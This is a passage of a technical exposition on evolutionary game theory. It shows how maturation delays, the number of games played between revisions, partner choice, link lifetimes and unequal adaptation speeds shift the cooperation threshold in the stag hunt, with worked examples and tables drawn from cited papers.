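To find the threshold, suppose the share of stag hunters stays constant while the whole population grows at a rate λ. One delay ago there were fewer parents than there are adults today, by a factor of e^(−λτ). The number of newcomers per present adult is therefore the payoff multiplied by e^(−λτ), and subtracting the death rate of 1 gives the strategy's growth rate. The share can stay constant only if both strategies grow at the rate λ, so

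1 + λ = 5x e^(−λτ_S) = 3e^(−λτ_H).

This balance condition discounts each payoff for its delay, much as an investor discounts a late payment, with the population's growth rate as the interest rate. In a growing population, a child who arrives later makes up a smaller share of the population because the population is larger by then.

If the two delays are equal, the discounts cancel and x is 0.6 again. *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*, a 2004 paper by Jan Alboszta and Jacek Miękisz, proves that in games where the rarer strategy has the higher payoff, equal delays between play and birth, however long, neither move the stable mixture nor make it unstable. In one of its examples, players get 1 if they differ from their partner and 0 if they match. Each strategy then produces offspring in proportion to x(1 − x), so newcomers always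 divide evenly between the strategies and the population moves towards one half without overshooting. The proof does not cover stag hunts, but the discounts cancel in their thresholds too.

Unequal delays move the threshold only because the number of parents changes over time. If people instead copy each other based on old payoffs, the threshold stays at 0.6, even when news of stag hunts travels more slowly than news of hare hunts.

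### A delay for stag hunters

Suppose hare hunters' children join at once and only stag hunters' children are late. With τ_H = 0, the balance condition gives 1 + λ = 3, so the population at the threshold grows at a rate of 2. Stag hunters must match that rate, which requires 5x e^(−2τ_S) = 3. The threshold is therefore

0.6e^(2τ_S).

With a delay of 0.1, a tenth of an adult lifetime, the threshold share of stag hunters rises from 0.6 to 0.733. A population that has long been growing steadily with 65 percent stag hunters then moves to all-hare, whereas without the delay it would move to all-stag. As with shared delays, the outcome also depends on the population's history, which now includes its past size as well as its past share of stag hunters.

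The threshold reaches 1 when τ_S is ln(5/3)/2, or about 0.255. Above that delay, a few hare hunters can invade a population of stag hunters, and all-hare is the only stable outcome. With τ_S = 0.3, for example, a population of stag hunters grows at a rate of about 1.86, while hare hunters grow at 2. All-stag still has the higher payoff in the original game, since a stag hunter among other stag hunters has five offspring to a hare hunter's three, but those offspring arrive too late for the population to grow as fast.

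Two later models replace the exponential discount with simpler formulas. Fic and colleagues put the juveniles of each strategy in a separate compartment, called a kindergarten. Each juvenile has the same chance of maturing at every moment, so waiting times vary at random around an average of τ. This changes the discount from e^(−λτ) to 1/(1 + λτ). The new discount is milder because, compared with a fixed delay of τ, juveniles that mature early raise the average weight more than those that mature late lower it.

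*Small time delay approximation in replicator dynamics* (Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Vardanyan, 2023) keeps the fixed delay but approximates its effect with the first term of a Taylor series, which gives a discount of 1 − λτ. The table gives the results for the running example when only stag hunters have a delay.

| Model | Discount | Threshold | Threshold at τ_S = 0.1 | Delay at which all-stag stops being stable |
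|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | e^(−λτ) | 0.6e^(2τ_S) | 0.733 | 0.255 |
| Random delay with average τ_S | 1/(1 + λτ) | 0.6(1 + 2τ_S) | 0.720 | 0.333 |
| Small-delay approximation | 1 − λτ | 0.6/(1 − 2τ_S) | 0.750 | 0.200 |

The three thresholds are close at a delay of 0.1, but the delays that eliminate the stag outcome differ considerably. The approximation underestimates this delay because it is meant only for small delays. The first two rows differ because they describe different populations. If some stag hunters' children mature much sooner than others, all-stag can survive a longer average delay than if all the children took equally long to mature.

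### Why the size of the payoffs now matters

Miękisz and Bodnar point out that when the delays are unequal, multiplying all payoffs by the same number or adding the same number to all of them can move the threshold. Both changes affect the growth rate, and therefore the discount.

At a growth rate of 2, the population in the running example multiplies more than sevenfold in one adult lifetime, which is why a delay of a quarter of a lifetime is enough to eliminate the stag outcome. If every payoff were only two fifths as large, two stag hunters would have 2 offspring each and a hare hunter would have 1.2. The undelayed threshold would still be 0.6, but the population at that threshold would grow at a rate of only 0.2. All-stag would then remain stable until τ_S reached about 2.55, ten times the earlier limit.

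Adding 1 to every payoff has the opposite effect. The growth rate at the threshold rises from 2 to 3, and a delay of 0.1 for stag raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.88 instead of 0.733. Two populations with the same incentives to hunt stag can therefore have very different thresholds if one is growing faster.

### A delay for hare hunters

If only hare hunters' children are late, the balance condition becomes

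1 + λ = 5x = 3e^(−λτ_H).

The second equality has no simple solution, but it is easy to solve numerically.

| Delay for hare, τ_H | Growth rate at the threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 1.57 | 0.513 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.381 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.324 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.237 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.220 |

Delaying hare hunters' children by about 0.12 lowers the threshold to one half, and with longer delays all-stag has the larger basin. Each further increase in the delay has less effect, and the threshold never falls below 0.2. A delay of 0.1 lowers the threshold by 0.087 when it applies to hare hunters' children, but raises it by 0.133 when it applies to stag hunters' children. The effect is smaller for hare because the delay slows the population's growth at the threshold, which makes the discount milder. Delaying stag hunters' children doesn't slow growth there, because hare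 hunters determine the growth rate and their own children still arrive at once.

The limit of 0.2 is 1/a, the share of stag hunters at which each has one child on average. Below that share, their numbers shrink. Hare hunters have three children each, so their numbers always grow, however slowly. Miękisz and Bodnar conclude that cooperation "under no circumstances" becomes the only stable outcome in this game. Fic and colleagues find the same in their compartment model, where all-hare is stable whatever the two delays are.

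This asymmetry comes from the payoff of 0 for hunting stag alone. When almost everyone hunts hare, a stag hunter almost never finds a partner and has almost no children. A delay can shrink the hare hunters' advantage, but it doesn't give him more children. All-stag is more vulnerable to delays because a hare hunter among stag hunters still has three children, which are worth more than a stag hunter's five if the five arrive late enough.

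The conclusion that delay can't eliminate the hare outcome holds for the running example and games like it, but not for every stag hunt. Suppose a hunter who tries for a stag alone gets 2 instead of 0, with the other payoffs unchanged. The threshold without delay is then one third. A lone stag hunter's family grows at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1, and hare hunters grow more slowly once τ_H exceeds ln(3/2), or about 0.41. Above that value, a few stag hunters can invade a population of hare hunters, and all-stag is the only stable outcome. The balance condition implies that delay can eliminate the hare outcome whenever a lone stag hunter has more than one child.

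A delay for defectors can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game with two stable outcomes. Miękisz and Bodnar use payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating alone, 5 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual defection. A population of cooperators grows at a rate of 2, so children who arrive later add less to a strategy's share of the population. A rare defector's five children count as only 5e^(−2τ) if they arrive τ late. This is less than the cooperators' 3 when the delay exceeds about 0.255, so all-cooperate becomes stable, while all-defect remains stable. The stag hunt gives the same figure because the two payoffs and the growth rate are the same. If the defectors' delay is 1 and cooperators have none, the threshold share of cooperators is about 0.55.

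### When both strategies have delays

All-stag can survive a much longer stag delay if hare also has a delay, because hare's delay lowers the growth rate that stag hunters have to match. When stag's delay is twice hare's, all-stag disappears only once τ_S reaches about 1.28 and τ_H about 0.64, compared with a limit of 0.255 for τ_S when hare has no delay.

When both delays are much longer than an adult lifetime, the stability of all-stag depends on their ratio. Stag hunters then multiply about fivefold in each interval of τ_S, and hare hunters about threefold in each interval of τ_H, so their growth rates are close to ln 5/τ_S and ln 3/τ_H. All-stag is stable if the stag hunters' rate is larger, so stag's delay can be up to about 1.46 times as long as hare's. The midge's youth lasts hundreds of times longer than its adult life, so this limit would be nearly right for a similar animal. If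 its hare hunters took 15 days to mature, all-stag would be stable even if its stag hunters took almost 22.

The same reasoning explains a limit that Miękisz and Bodnar give for the case where hare's delay is twice stag's. As both delays grow in that ratio, the threshold falls towards √3/5, or about 0.346. Hare hunters triple over their own delay, so they multiply by √3 over stag's delay, which is half as long. Stag hunters keep pace if they have √3 children each on average, so 5x = √3 at the threshold.

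This limit is higher than the 0.2 that the threshold approaches when only hare's delay lengthens. In that case, hare hunters' growth falls almost to zero while stag hunters' children are still born without delay, so a stag hunter who barely replaces himself can keep up. When both delays lengthen together, stag hunters' growth slows too.

### What happens when growth stops

A population cannot keep multiplying sevenfold in every adult lifetime. Miękisz and Bodnar restrict their examples to growing populations and do not say what happens to the stag hunt when growth stops, but the balance condition suggests that delays would no longer affect the threshold. Suppose crowding raises the death rate of all adults from 1 to 2. The population at the threshold then grows at a rate of 1 instead of 2, and a delay of 0.1 for stag raises the threshold only to 0.663. If the death rate reaches 3, hare hunters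 just replace themselves and λ is zero. The discount e^(−λτ) is then 1 for both strategies, so the threshold returns to 0.6 whatever the delays are.

This inference from the model depends on the assumption that every child survives to join the adults. In a population of constant size, there are as many parents today as there were one delay ago, so a late child adds as much to its strategy's share of the population as an early one. In a shrinking population, a late child would add more because it would join a smaller population, so a longer delay would help the strategy that has it.

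If children can die during the delay, a longer delay puts a strategy at a disadvantage even without population growth. With a constant juvenile death rate of μ, a fraction e^(−μτ) survive to adulthood, so the full discount is e^(−(λ + μ)τ), and juvenile mortality affects the threshold in the same way as population growth. In the running example with zero growth, a juvenile death rate of 1 and a delay for stag only, the threshold becomes 0.6e^(τ_S). It is 0.663 at a delay of 0.1 and reaches 1 at a delay of about 0.51.

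A model of a limited population supports this, although it concerns the snowdrift game rather than the stag hunt. In *Intrinsic noise in structured replicator dynamics modelling time delays*, Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi (2024) assume that crowding kills both adults and juveniles, so the population settles at a finite size. Without delays, or with equal ones, half the adults cooperate. If defectors' young take an average of 5 time units to mature, cooperators take over the whole adult population once theirs take less than about 2. Unequal delays can therefore change the outcome greatly in a population that has stopped growing, as long as juveniles can die before they mature.

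Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi also simulate the same population with random births and deaths. Even when both strategies have the same delay, the average share of cooperators rises above one half as that delay lengthens. With 30 adults of each kind, both strategies have the same birth rate. If chance adds one adult, equally likely to be of either kind, the average birth rate becomes 91.51 for cooperators and 91.47 for defectors. This bias is larger when there are fewer adults, and longer delays reduce the number of adults by keeping more individuals in the juvenile stage. When defectors' average delay is 5, cooperators can have a delay of up to 5.35 and still make up more than half of the adults. The bias depends on the payoffs of the snowdrift game, so we cannot infer from it which strategy chance would favour in a stag hunt.

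### Benefits that come late and costs that do not

All these models treat a payoff as a number of births. But in many conflicts the reward is more offspring and the cost is a risk of death, which takes effect at once. *Instant cost and delayed reward* (Argasinski, Rudnicki and Szczelina, 2026) therefore models births and deaths separately. It multiplies a strategy's births, but not its deaths, by the population's size one delay ago divided by its present size. This ratio is below 1 in a growing population and above 1 in a shrinking one. A strategy that trades a higher risk of death for more offspring therefore does worse when the population is growing than when it is shrinking, even if all strategies have the same delay.

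Equal delays leave the threshold in a stag hunt unchanged only if the costs and benefits arrive together. Suppose a lone stag hunter's payoff of 0 consists of 2 births minus an additional death rate of 2, because hunting a stag alone is dangerous, while all the other payoffs are births. Without a delay, the threshold is 0.6. If everyone's births are delayed by 0.2, the population at the threshold grows at a rate of about 1.31, which reduces the value of each birth to 0.77. The delay doesn't reduce the additional death rate of lone stag hunters, so the threshold rises to about 0.64.

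Argasinski and colleagues study the Hawk-Dove game, in which players compete for food. Two Hawks fight and the loser may die, a Dove gives way to a Hawk, and two Doves share without injury. In the standard model, a cause of death that affects both strategies equally cannot change their shares of the population. With a maturation delay, such a cause can change the shares because it changes how fast the population grows. When they add a seasonal rise and fall in the death rate of all adults, the shares of Hawks and Doves also rise and fall. They do not study stag hunts or unequal delays, which they leave to future research.

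This suggests that the threshold in a stag hunt with unequal delays would vary with the seasons or the number of predators. If the young of stag hunters mature slowly, the stag convention would be most vulnerable when food is plentiful and the population is growing fast.

How crowding limits the population also matters in these simulations. If newcomers have to find a free nest site once they mature, the fluctuations caused by the delay disappear near the resting state. The results are much less regular if crowding instead reduces the number of eggs at the time of laying. In one example, with time measured in units of the average interval between a player's contests, the resting state becomes unstable at a delay of about 2.5. The population behaves chaotically when the delay is between about 39.2 and 39.6. Its size can swing between 3 and 11,000. The balance condition relies on a constant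 growth rate, and these results show that this assumption is not always safe. However, they come from a game that has a stable mixture, so they do not show that a stag hunt would behave chaotically.

### Hunts that take different lengths of time

Strategies can also differ in how long the interaction itself lasts. A stag hunt might take all day and a hare hunt an hour, so the stag hunter gives up the chance to do something else. *Interaction times change evolutionary outcomes* (Křivan and Cressman, 2017) develops a theory of games with this feature. All players are in pairs, and how long a pair stays together depends on the two strategies. When a pair splits up, the players collect their payoffs and immediately form new pairs at random with others who have just become free. One of the paper's two measures of success is the average payoff per unit of time.

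A population that uses a single strategy is then stable if its members earn more per unit of time with each other than a rare outsider earns with them. Suppose that in the running example a joint stag hunt lasts for time T and every other pairing lasts for time 1. Stag hunters earn 5/T from each other and a hare hunter among them earns 3, so all-stag is stable only if T is less than 5/3. All-hare is stable for any T, because a lone stag hunter earns nothing. Late offspring produce the same asymmetry for the same reason.

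The threshold also rises with the length of the stag hunt. If T is 1.2, stag hunters have to spend 72 percent of their time with each other to earn as much as hare hunters. But joint stag hunts last longer than other pairings, so at any moment slightly more stag hunters are paired with each other than random meetings alone would produce. This assortment lowers the population share they need to about 71 percent.

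Křivan and Cressman also study a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which long partnerships help rather than hinder cooperation. In every round, a cooperator loses 1 and its partner gains 2. If all pairs last equally long, defectors always do best. But if pairs of cooperators last more than nine times as long as other pairs, a mixture of cooperators and defectors is also stable, and a threshold separates it from the all-defector outcome. If they instead measure success as a player's average payoff divided by the average length of an interaction, three times as long is enough.

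A longer stag hunt still ends with one stag, so each extra hour lowers the hunters' rate of return. In the repeated game, however, a longer partnership adds a payoff with each round and also keeps cooperators away from defectors.

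## How fast players revise their strategies and change partners

The replicator equation compares the average payoffs of the two strategies. Players can learn these averages only if they hunt many times between changes of strategy. A player who reconsiders after a single hunt responds mostly to the partner he happened to draw. Depending on how players use so little evidence, frequent revision can eliminate the all-stag outcome or make it the more likely one. Stag hunters also run less risk if they can quickly leave a partner who hunts hare.

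### Selection after only a few games

In *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2006) change the Moran process so that only s randomly chosen pairs play before each replacement. A player's chance of reproducing is proportional to their payoff from those s games alone.

Their stag hunt has payoffs of 1, 0.01, 0.8 and 0.2 and a population of 100. When s is large, the border between the two basins is near 0.49, the usual threshold. The border moves up as s falls, and at s = 1 all-hare is the only attractor. Risk dominance can't explain this, because the usual threshold is just below one half, which makes all-stag narrowly risk-dominant.

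The case of s = 1 is simple enough to work out by hand. Only two people have earned anything, so one of them must be the parent. If both hunt stag, the newcomer hunts stag, however much or little a stag is worth. If both hunt hare, the newcomer hunts hare. The payoffs matter only in a mixed pair, where the parent is the stag hunter with probability b/(b + c). In a large population, the parent therefore hunts stag with probability

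x² + 2x(1 − x) × b/(b + c).

The player who makes way for the newcomer hunts stag with probability x. Subtracting this gives the expected change in the number of stag hunters,

x(1 − x) × (b − c)/(b + c),

which is negative at every mixture if c exceeds b. In the running example b is 0 and c is 3, so the stag hunter in a mixed pair never reproduces. Raising the value of a shared stag from 5 to 5,000 would not help. In the game with payoffs 4, 1, 0 and 2, where a lone stag hunter earns more than his hare-hunting partner, the same formula makes all-stag the only attractor.

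Roca and colleagues examined all twelve types of symmetric game with two players and two strategies. In every type, rapid selection favours the strategy that earns more in a mixed pair, so even a strategy that is always the better choice can lose. For example, with payoffs of 1, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.01, cooperating earns more against either kind of partner, but at s = 1 defectors take over unless almost everyone cooperates at the start.

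Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, also derive the odds for a finite population. If c exceeds b and a large population starts with k hare hunters, the stag hunters' chance of eliminating them at s = 1 is about

((b + c)/(2c))^k.

In the running example this is (1/2)^k, so ten hare hunters take over more than 99.9 percent of the time.

With more games between replacements, the threshold returns to its usual value. The threshold is the share of stag hunters at which a parent, chosen with probability proportional to earnings, is as likely to hunt stag as a player chosen at random. The table gives its value for the running example in a large population.

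| Games before each replacement (s) | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | None (all-hare always wins) |
| 2 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.61 |
| No limit | 0.60 |

The effect persists in large populations. A single replacement changes almost nothing there, but many replacements occur, and each depends on the same small number of games. In their 2009 review, Roca and colleagues find that the border shifts in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, although chance blurs it in the smallest one.

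Sánchez, Cuesta and Roca had already seen the shift in their simulations for *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory*, which used payoffs of 6, 0, 5 and 1. The usual threshold for these payoffs is one half. At s = 1, every starting mixture they tried in a population of 1,000 ended with all players hunting hare. The result was similar when less successful players were more likely to die.

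One objection to the model is that only people who have just played can reproduce, so a population of 1,000 may in effect be a population of two. Roca and colleagues tested this by giving everyone some fitness from sources other than the game. When this background fitness was a tenth of the typical earnings from the game, the results hardly changed. When the two were about equal, the border still moved noticeably, but less. When the background fitness was ten times as large, the game had almost no influence and the outcome depended on chance.

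The running example shows why background fitness matters. Suppose that for each game played, the whole population also receives B points from elsewhere, shared equally. At s = 1, the number of stag hunters then tends to grow if

10x/(10 + B) > 6x/(3 + B) + 6(1 − x)/(6 + B).

All-stag becomes stable once B exceeds 7.5. The threshold is about 0.71 when B is 30 and 0.63 when B is 100, and it approaches 0.6 as B grows. With a background, a larger catch improves a player's odds of reproducing because nobody is certain to reproduce. Without one, two successful stag hunters are certain to supply the next parent, but so are two hare hunters, so the larger catch gives no advantage. Rapid selection therefore threatens a stag convention mainly when a handful of recent games decides who gets copied. If people also judge each other by their wealth, skill or reputation, the usual threshold is a better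 guide.

### When a lucky pair converts everyone

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, also let players revise after little experience but reach the opposite conclusion. In each period, every player plays once with a random partner, and the strategy with the higher average payoff in that period gains players. As random mistakes become vanishingly rare, the population spends almost all its time in the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

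Suppose 100 hunters with the running example's payoffs are all hunting hare, and two switch to stag by mistake. If those two happen to meet, stag hunters earn an average of 5 and hare hunters earn an average of 3. If everyone then adopts the more successful strategy, the whole population switches to stag.

Leaving all-stag is much harder. If 28 players hunt hare by mistake and each spoils the hunt of a different stag hunter, the other 44 stag hunters still earn 5 each. The average for all 72 stag hunters is then 220/72, or about 3.06, which is just above the 3 earned by hunting hare. It takes 29 mistakes to bring the average below 3. But when everyone plays everyone, all-stag is the easier of the two states to leave.

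The population also moves to all-stag soon enough to matter. If each player errs one time in a hundred and everyone revises every period, the average wait is about 270 periods.

In a very small population, a single hare hunter can lower stag's average too far. Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, shows that the risk-dominant strategy wins when the population is smaller than

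(2a − b − c)/(a − c).

This is only 3.5 in the running example, but it rises to 51 if a hare is worth 4.9. One spoiled hunt among 49 stag hunters lowers their average from 5 to about 4.90, and it lowers the average more when there are fewer stag hunters.

Miękisz also finds that the result reverses in large populations if only one player revises at a time. When two stag hunters happen to meet, only one hare hunter then switches to stag, instead of all of them. Players are paired anew each period, so stag hunters must happen to meet again for the next one to switch. Once there are four stag hunters, a single pair of them meeting is not enough, because it gives stag an average payoff of only 2.5. The larger the population, the longer these favorable pairings must continue before the share of stag hunters reaches 0.6. For any sufficiently small but fixed error rate, a large enough population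 therefore spends nearly all its time close to all-hare.

So the prediction depends on which quantity one takes to its limit first. Making mistakes rarer in a population of fixed size leads to all-stag, while making the population larger at a fixed error rate leads to all-hare. Neither order is more correct in general. Miękisz concludes that anyone applying the model has to estimate both the population size and the error rate.

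### Averages and individual comparisons

Playing few games does not in itself favour either strategy. In the model of Roca and colleagues, 50 games among 100 players amount to one game each on average, and the running example's threshold is then only about 0.61. Their result requires far fewer games and a rule that lets a lucky pair produce at most one newcomer. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, players compare the strategies' average payoffs. If only two people hunt stag, their luck determines its average payoff, but one person's bad luck barely changes that average when almost everyone hunts stag.

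*Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* shows what happens without these averages. Each player meets k random partners, then compares his payoff with one other player's and copies that player's strategy if it earned more, though he occasionally makes a mistake. With one partner each, all-hare is stochastically stable as long as a hare is worth anything. A single hare hunter can start the move away from all-stag, because his partner earns nothing and may copy him, whereas it takes two stag hunters to start the move away from all-hare.

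With four partners each, a hare hunter in the running example earns 12. A stag hunter earns 15 if three of his four hunts succeed and 10 if two do. A stag hunter is therefore worth copying only if at least three of his partners also hunt stag, so it takes four mistakes before the first such hunter appears. Two hare hunters who share a stag-hunting partner are enough to make that partner switch to hare.

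| Rule for 100 hunters | Mistakes to leave all-hare | Mistakes to leave all-stag | Outcome favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays everyone and chooses the best reply | 60 | 40 | all-hare |
| One partner each, compare the strategies' averages | 2 | 29 | all-stag |
| One partner each, compare with one person | 2 | 1 | all-hare |
| Four partners each, compare with one person | 4 | 2 | all-hare |

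The theorem also covers other values of a hare. With four partners and a stag worth 5, all-stag is the only stochastically stable state if a hare is worth less than 1.25, and all-hare is the only one if a hare is worth more than 2.5. Between those values, leaving either state takes the same number of mistakes, so both are stochastically stable.

Simulations with 100 players show that counting the mistakes needed to leave each state can mislead here. If a hare is worth 2, leaving either state takes three mistakes and some luck in who meets whom. To leave all-hare, one of three stag hunters must meet the other two. To leave all-stag, three hare hunters must all meet the same stag hunter, which is rarer by a factor of roughly the population size. When players chose whom to imitate from the whole population, they spent nearly all the time in all-stag. *Effects of sampling interaction partners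 and competitors in evolutionary games* concludes that the limit of vanishing noise may be of limited use in modelling.

Whether people copy the same people they play with also affects the threshold. If a stag hunter always plays the hare hunter he compares himself with, that game is one of his k hunts and it is sure to fail. His average payoff per hunt falls from 5x to 5x(k − 1)/k, and the threshold becomes

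0.6k/(k − 1).

The required share of stag hunters is about 0.67 with ten partners, 0.8 with four and 0.9 with three. With one or two partners, no share is large enough, and all-hare is the only stable outcome even in an infinite population. With one partner, as at s = 1, only comparisons within a mixed pair matter.

### Learning whom to visit

So far, the hunters have been paired at random. Skyrms and Pemantle, in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, let them learn whom to visit. Each day, every player visits one other player, chosen with probability proportional to the weight he gives that person. All weights start at 1. After a visit, the visitor adds his payoff to the weight he gives the host, and the host adds his own payoff to the weight he gives the visitor.

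Suppose there are five stag hunters and five hare hunters with the running example's payoffs. On his first visit, a stag hunter chooses another stag hunter with probability 4/9. If he does, he earns 5 and his weight for that partner rises from 1 to 6. He then chooses a stag hunter on his next visit with probability 9/14, or 64 percent. Visits to hare hunters earn him nothing, so his weights for them stay at 1 while his weights for stag hunters grow.

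A hare hunter earns the same from any partner, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. Hare hunters still end up with each other because their weights for one another grow from visits in both directions, while stag hunters stop visiting them. Skyrms and Pemantle prove that if nobody changes strategy, hunters of each type eventually visit only their own type.

The proof assumes that players never forget past payoffs. If old payoffs gradually lose weight, stag hunters still find each other, but a hare hunter can get stuck visiting the same stag hunter every day. This was rare in simulations with ten players whose weights shrank by a tenth each round. The model understates the harm of such visits because it ignores the time the stag hunter wastes on them.

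Once stag hunters and hare hunters have separated, the stag hunters earn more, so hare hunters have good reason to switch to stag. But stag hunters may give up hunting stag before the separation happens. Skyrms and Pemantle simulated 1,000 rounds of a game in which a shared stag is worth 1 and a hare 0.75. In each round, a player switched with probability q to whichever type had done best in the previous round.

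| Chance of a strategy change (q) | Initial weights | Runs ending in all-stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 22% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 71% |
| 0.1 or 0.01 | 1,000 | Under 1% |

This game has a threshold of 0.75, which makes it harder for stag hunters than the running example. Slower strategy change still made all-stag the usual outcome, because it gave the stag hunters time to find each other. In an evenly split population, stag hunting has the higher payoff once the assortment parameter r exceeds 0.5. When players revise often, most of them settle on hare before learning can raise r above that level.

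The last row of the table shows that slow revision of strategies is not enough if players change partners even more slowly. With initial weights of 1,000, a successful hunt worth 5 raises the chance of visiting a stag hunter in the group of ten by only about 0.03 percentage points. A single success would similarly do little to change whom people deal with if their habits are long established.

Larger hunts should make it harder to learn whom to trust. *Network formation by reinforcement learning* studies groups of three, in which each player picks two companions. A hare hunter always gets a payoff of 3, while a stag hunter gets 4 only if both companions also hunt stag. In a large, evenly split population, a stag hunter's first hunt succeeds a quarter of the time, compared with half in a two-player hunt, so he has fewer early successes to learn from.

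### Links that last longer

Partnerships can also sort themselves without anyone remembering past payoffs, if good ones simply last longer. Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, call their version of this idea active linking. Two unlinked players of types i and j form a link at a rate α_iα_j, where each α measures how eagerly that type seeks new partners. Existing links break at a rate γ_ij, so their average lifetime is 1/γ_ij. The fraction of possible links that exist at any moment settles at

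φ_ij = α_iα_j/(α_iα_j + γ_ij).

A player's payoff is the total from all his current links. If links come and go much faster than strategies change, a partner to whom he is linked a fraction φ of the time is worth φ times the usual payoff. The population then evolves as if everyone played everyone in a game with the payoffs

aφ_SS, bφ_SH, cφ_SH and dφ_HH,

where S stands for stag and H for hare.

Suppose that in the running example all players are equally eager to find partners, but links between two stag hunters last twice as long as other links. If links are scarce, the fractions are nearly proportional to the lifetimes. The payoffs are then in the ratio 10:0:3:3, and the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

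The effect is smaller when links are common. If ordinary links exist half the time, doubling the lifetime of stag–stag links raises their fraction only from 1/2 to 2/3, and the threshold is 0.45. When each player is already linked to almost everyone else, longer lifetimes have almost no effect.

Stag hunters gain partly from hunting more often and partly from having better partners. If payoffs are averaged over a player's links instead of added up, the threshold with scarce links is 3/7, or about 0.43. It is also 3/7 if payoffs are added up but a hunter without a partner can take a hare alone, since each link is then worth only what it adds to a hare. More than half of the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 therefore remains with either change. Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, likewise find that active linking still supports cooperation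 in that game when they divide each player's payoff by the number of neighbours. On fixed networks, cooperation does not evolve when payoffs are divided this way.

The threshold also depends on which links break early. If stag hunters abandon hare hunters, so that mixed links last half as long as the other two kinds, the threshold is 0.46 when links are scarce and payoffs are added. Hare hunters then lose access to stag hunters but keep their links with each other. Pacheco and colleagues also consider link lifetimes proportional to the average payoff of the two partners. In the running example, the lifetimes are then in the ratio 5 for two stag hunters to 1.5 for a mixed pair to 3 for two hare hunters, and the threshold is about 0.31.

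Active linking can turn another game into a stag hunt, as well as make an existing stag hunt easier. Pacheco and colleagues take a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up 0.5 so that a partner gains 1. If links between cooperators last eight times as long as mixed links, fast linking turns this game into a stag hunt, with two stable outcomes and a threshold of a little over one third.

In simulations of that game with 100 players, half of them cooperators at the start, the formula remained accurate even when strategies changed somewhat faster than links. The outcome shifted to that of the original game only when strategies changed about 10 to 100 times as fast as links. The review *Coevolutionary games* (2009) describes this as a gradual crossover from the rescaled game to play on a fixed network.

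The assumption about how links form is less realistic. When all players are equally eager to form links, they are as likely to link to a defector as to a cooperator. *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks* (2022) notes that this contradicts empirical results. In the running example, the threshold would fall further if players generally preferred stag hunters as partners, although hare hunters would also gain from links to stag hunters.

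### Groups that form from changing links

Moreira extends active linking to a group version of the prisoner's dilemma, which is the N-person stag hunt without a minimum number of participants. If the return F on each unit contributed is less than the group size N, contributors get back less than they give, so contributions die out in a population without links. In Moreira's version, players draw their groups from their current links. Links between two contributors last longest, and any link that involves a non-contributor breaks ε times as fast.

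In the main example, 200 players form groups of four and F is 3. When all links last equally long, nobody contributes in the long run. When links to non-contributors break twice as fast, Moreira's formula gives a threshold at about 26 percent contributors, above which the population settles at about 62 percent. When they break four times as fast, the threshold falls to about 7 percent and the population settles at about 82 percent if it starts above that. Full participation is never stable, because a single non-contributor still does better than the contributors around it.

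A threshold of 7 percent is only 14 people, so the population can reach it by chance. When Moreira adds occasional random changes of strategy, the population crosses the threshold wherever it starts and spends most of its time near the stable mixture. In a second version, links between two contributors last longest, links between two non-contributors are the shortest-lived, and mixed links fall in between. The pattern is the same, but bad links must break faster to produce the same level of cooperation.

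These results also require links to change much faster than strategies. If strategies instead change much faster than links, each player's partners are effectively fixed, and contributions die out as before.

Moreira's simulations of a related model cover the speeds in between. The 1,000 players have an average of 16 links each. They drop their least rewarding group and link to a random person instead. The faster they do this relative to changing strategy, the lower the return needed for everyone to end up contributing. The return must be higher if players often misjudge which links to drop, but accuracy matters less than speed.

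## Unequal speeds of adaptation and the order of moves

Suppose again that villagers always hunt with herders, and each group copies only its own members. If the herders change their habits faster than the villagers, the outcome depends more on how the villagers start. Let x be the share of stag hunters among the villagers and y the share among the herders, and let the herders adapt k times as fast. With the running example's payoffs,

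dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5y − 3)

dy/dt = k·y(1 − y)(5x − 3).

Groups can adapt at different speeds because they have different habits or different amounts at stake. Multiplying all the herders' payoffs by k has the same effect as making them copy each other k times as often.

### Why the slower group's start counts for more

If both shares start above 0.6, both groups move to all-stag, and if both start below it, both move to all-hare. Speed matters only when one group starts above the threshold and the other below. Suppose 70 percent of the villagers and 45 percent of the herders hunt stag. Herders earn 3.5 from stag and 3 from hare, so more of them switch to stag. Villagers earn only 2.25 from stag, so more of them switch to hare. The outcome depends on which group's share reaches 0.6 first.

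Dividing one equation by the other removes time and puts each share on its own side:

[(5y − 3)/(y(1 − y))] dy = k [(5x − 3)/(x(1 − x))] dx.

Both sides can be integrated with the function

G(z) = −3 ln z − 2 ln(1 − z),

so G(y) − kG(x) stays constant as the groups adapt. The border between the two basins consists of the paths that end exactly at the unstable rest point, where both shares are 0.6. On the border, therefore,

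k[G(x) − G(0.6)] = G(y) − G(0.6).

Two curves satisfy this equation. The border is the curve where one share is above 0.6 and the other is below it. The second curve contains the paths that lead from the rest point to all-stag and all-hare.

In the example, G(0.70) − G(0.6) is 0.113 and G(0.45) − G(0.6) is 0.226, so the outcome switches at k = 2.00. With equal speeds, the villagers drop to 0.6 when the herders have climbed only to 0.494, and both groups end at all-hare. If the herders adapt four times as fast, they reach 0.6 when the villagers have fallen only to 0.672, and both groups end at all-stag.

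| Herders' speed relative to villagers (k) | Share of villagers needed for all-stag if herders start at 0.45 |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.849 |
| 1 | 0.738 |
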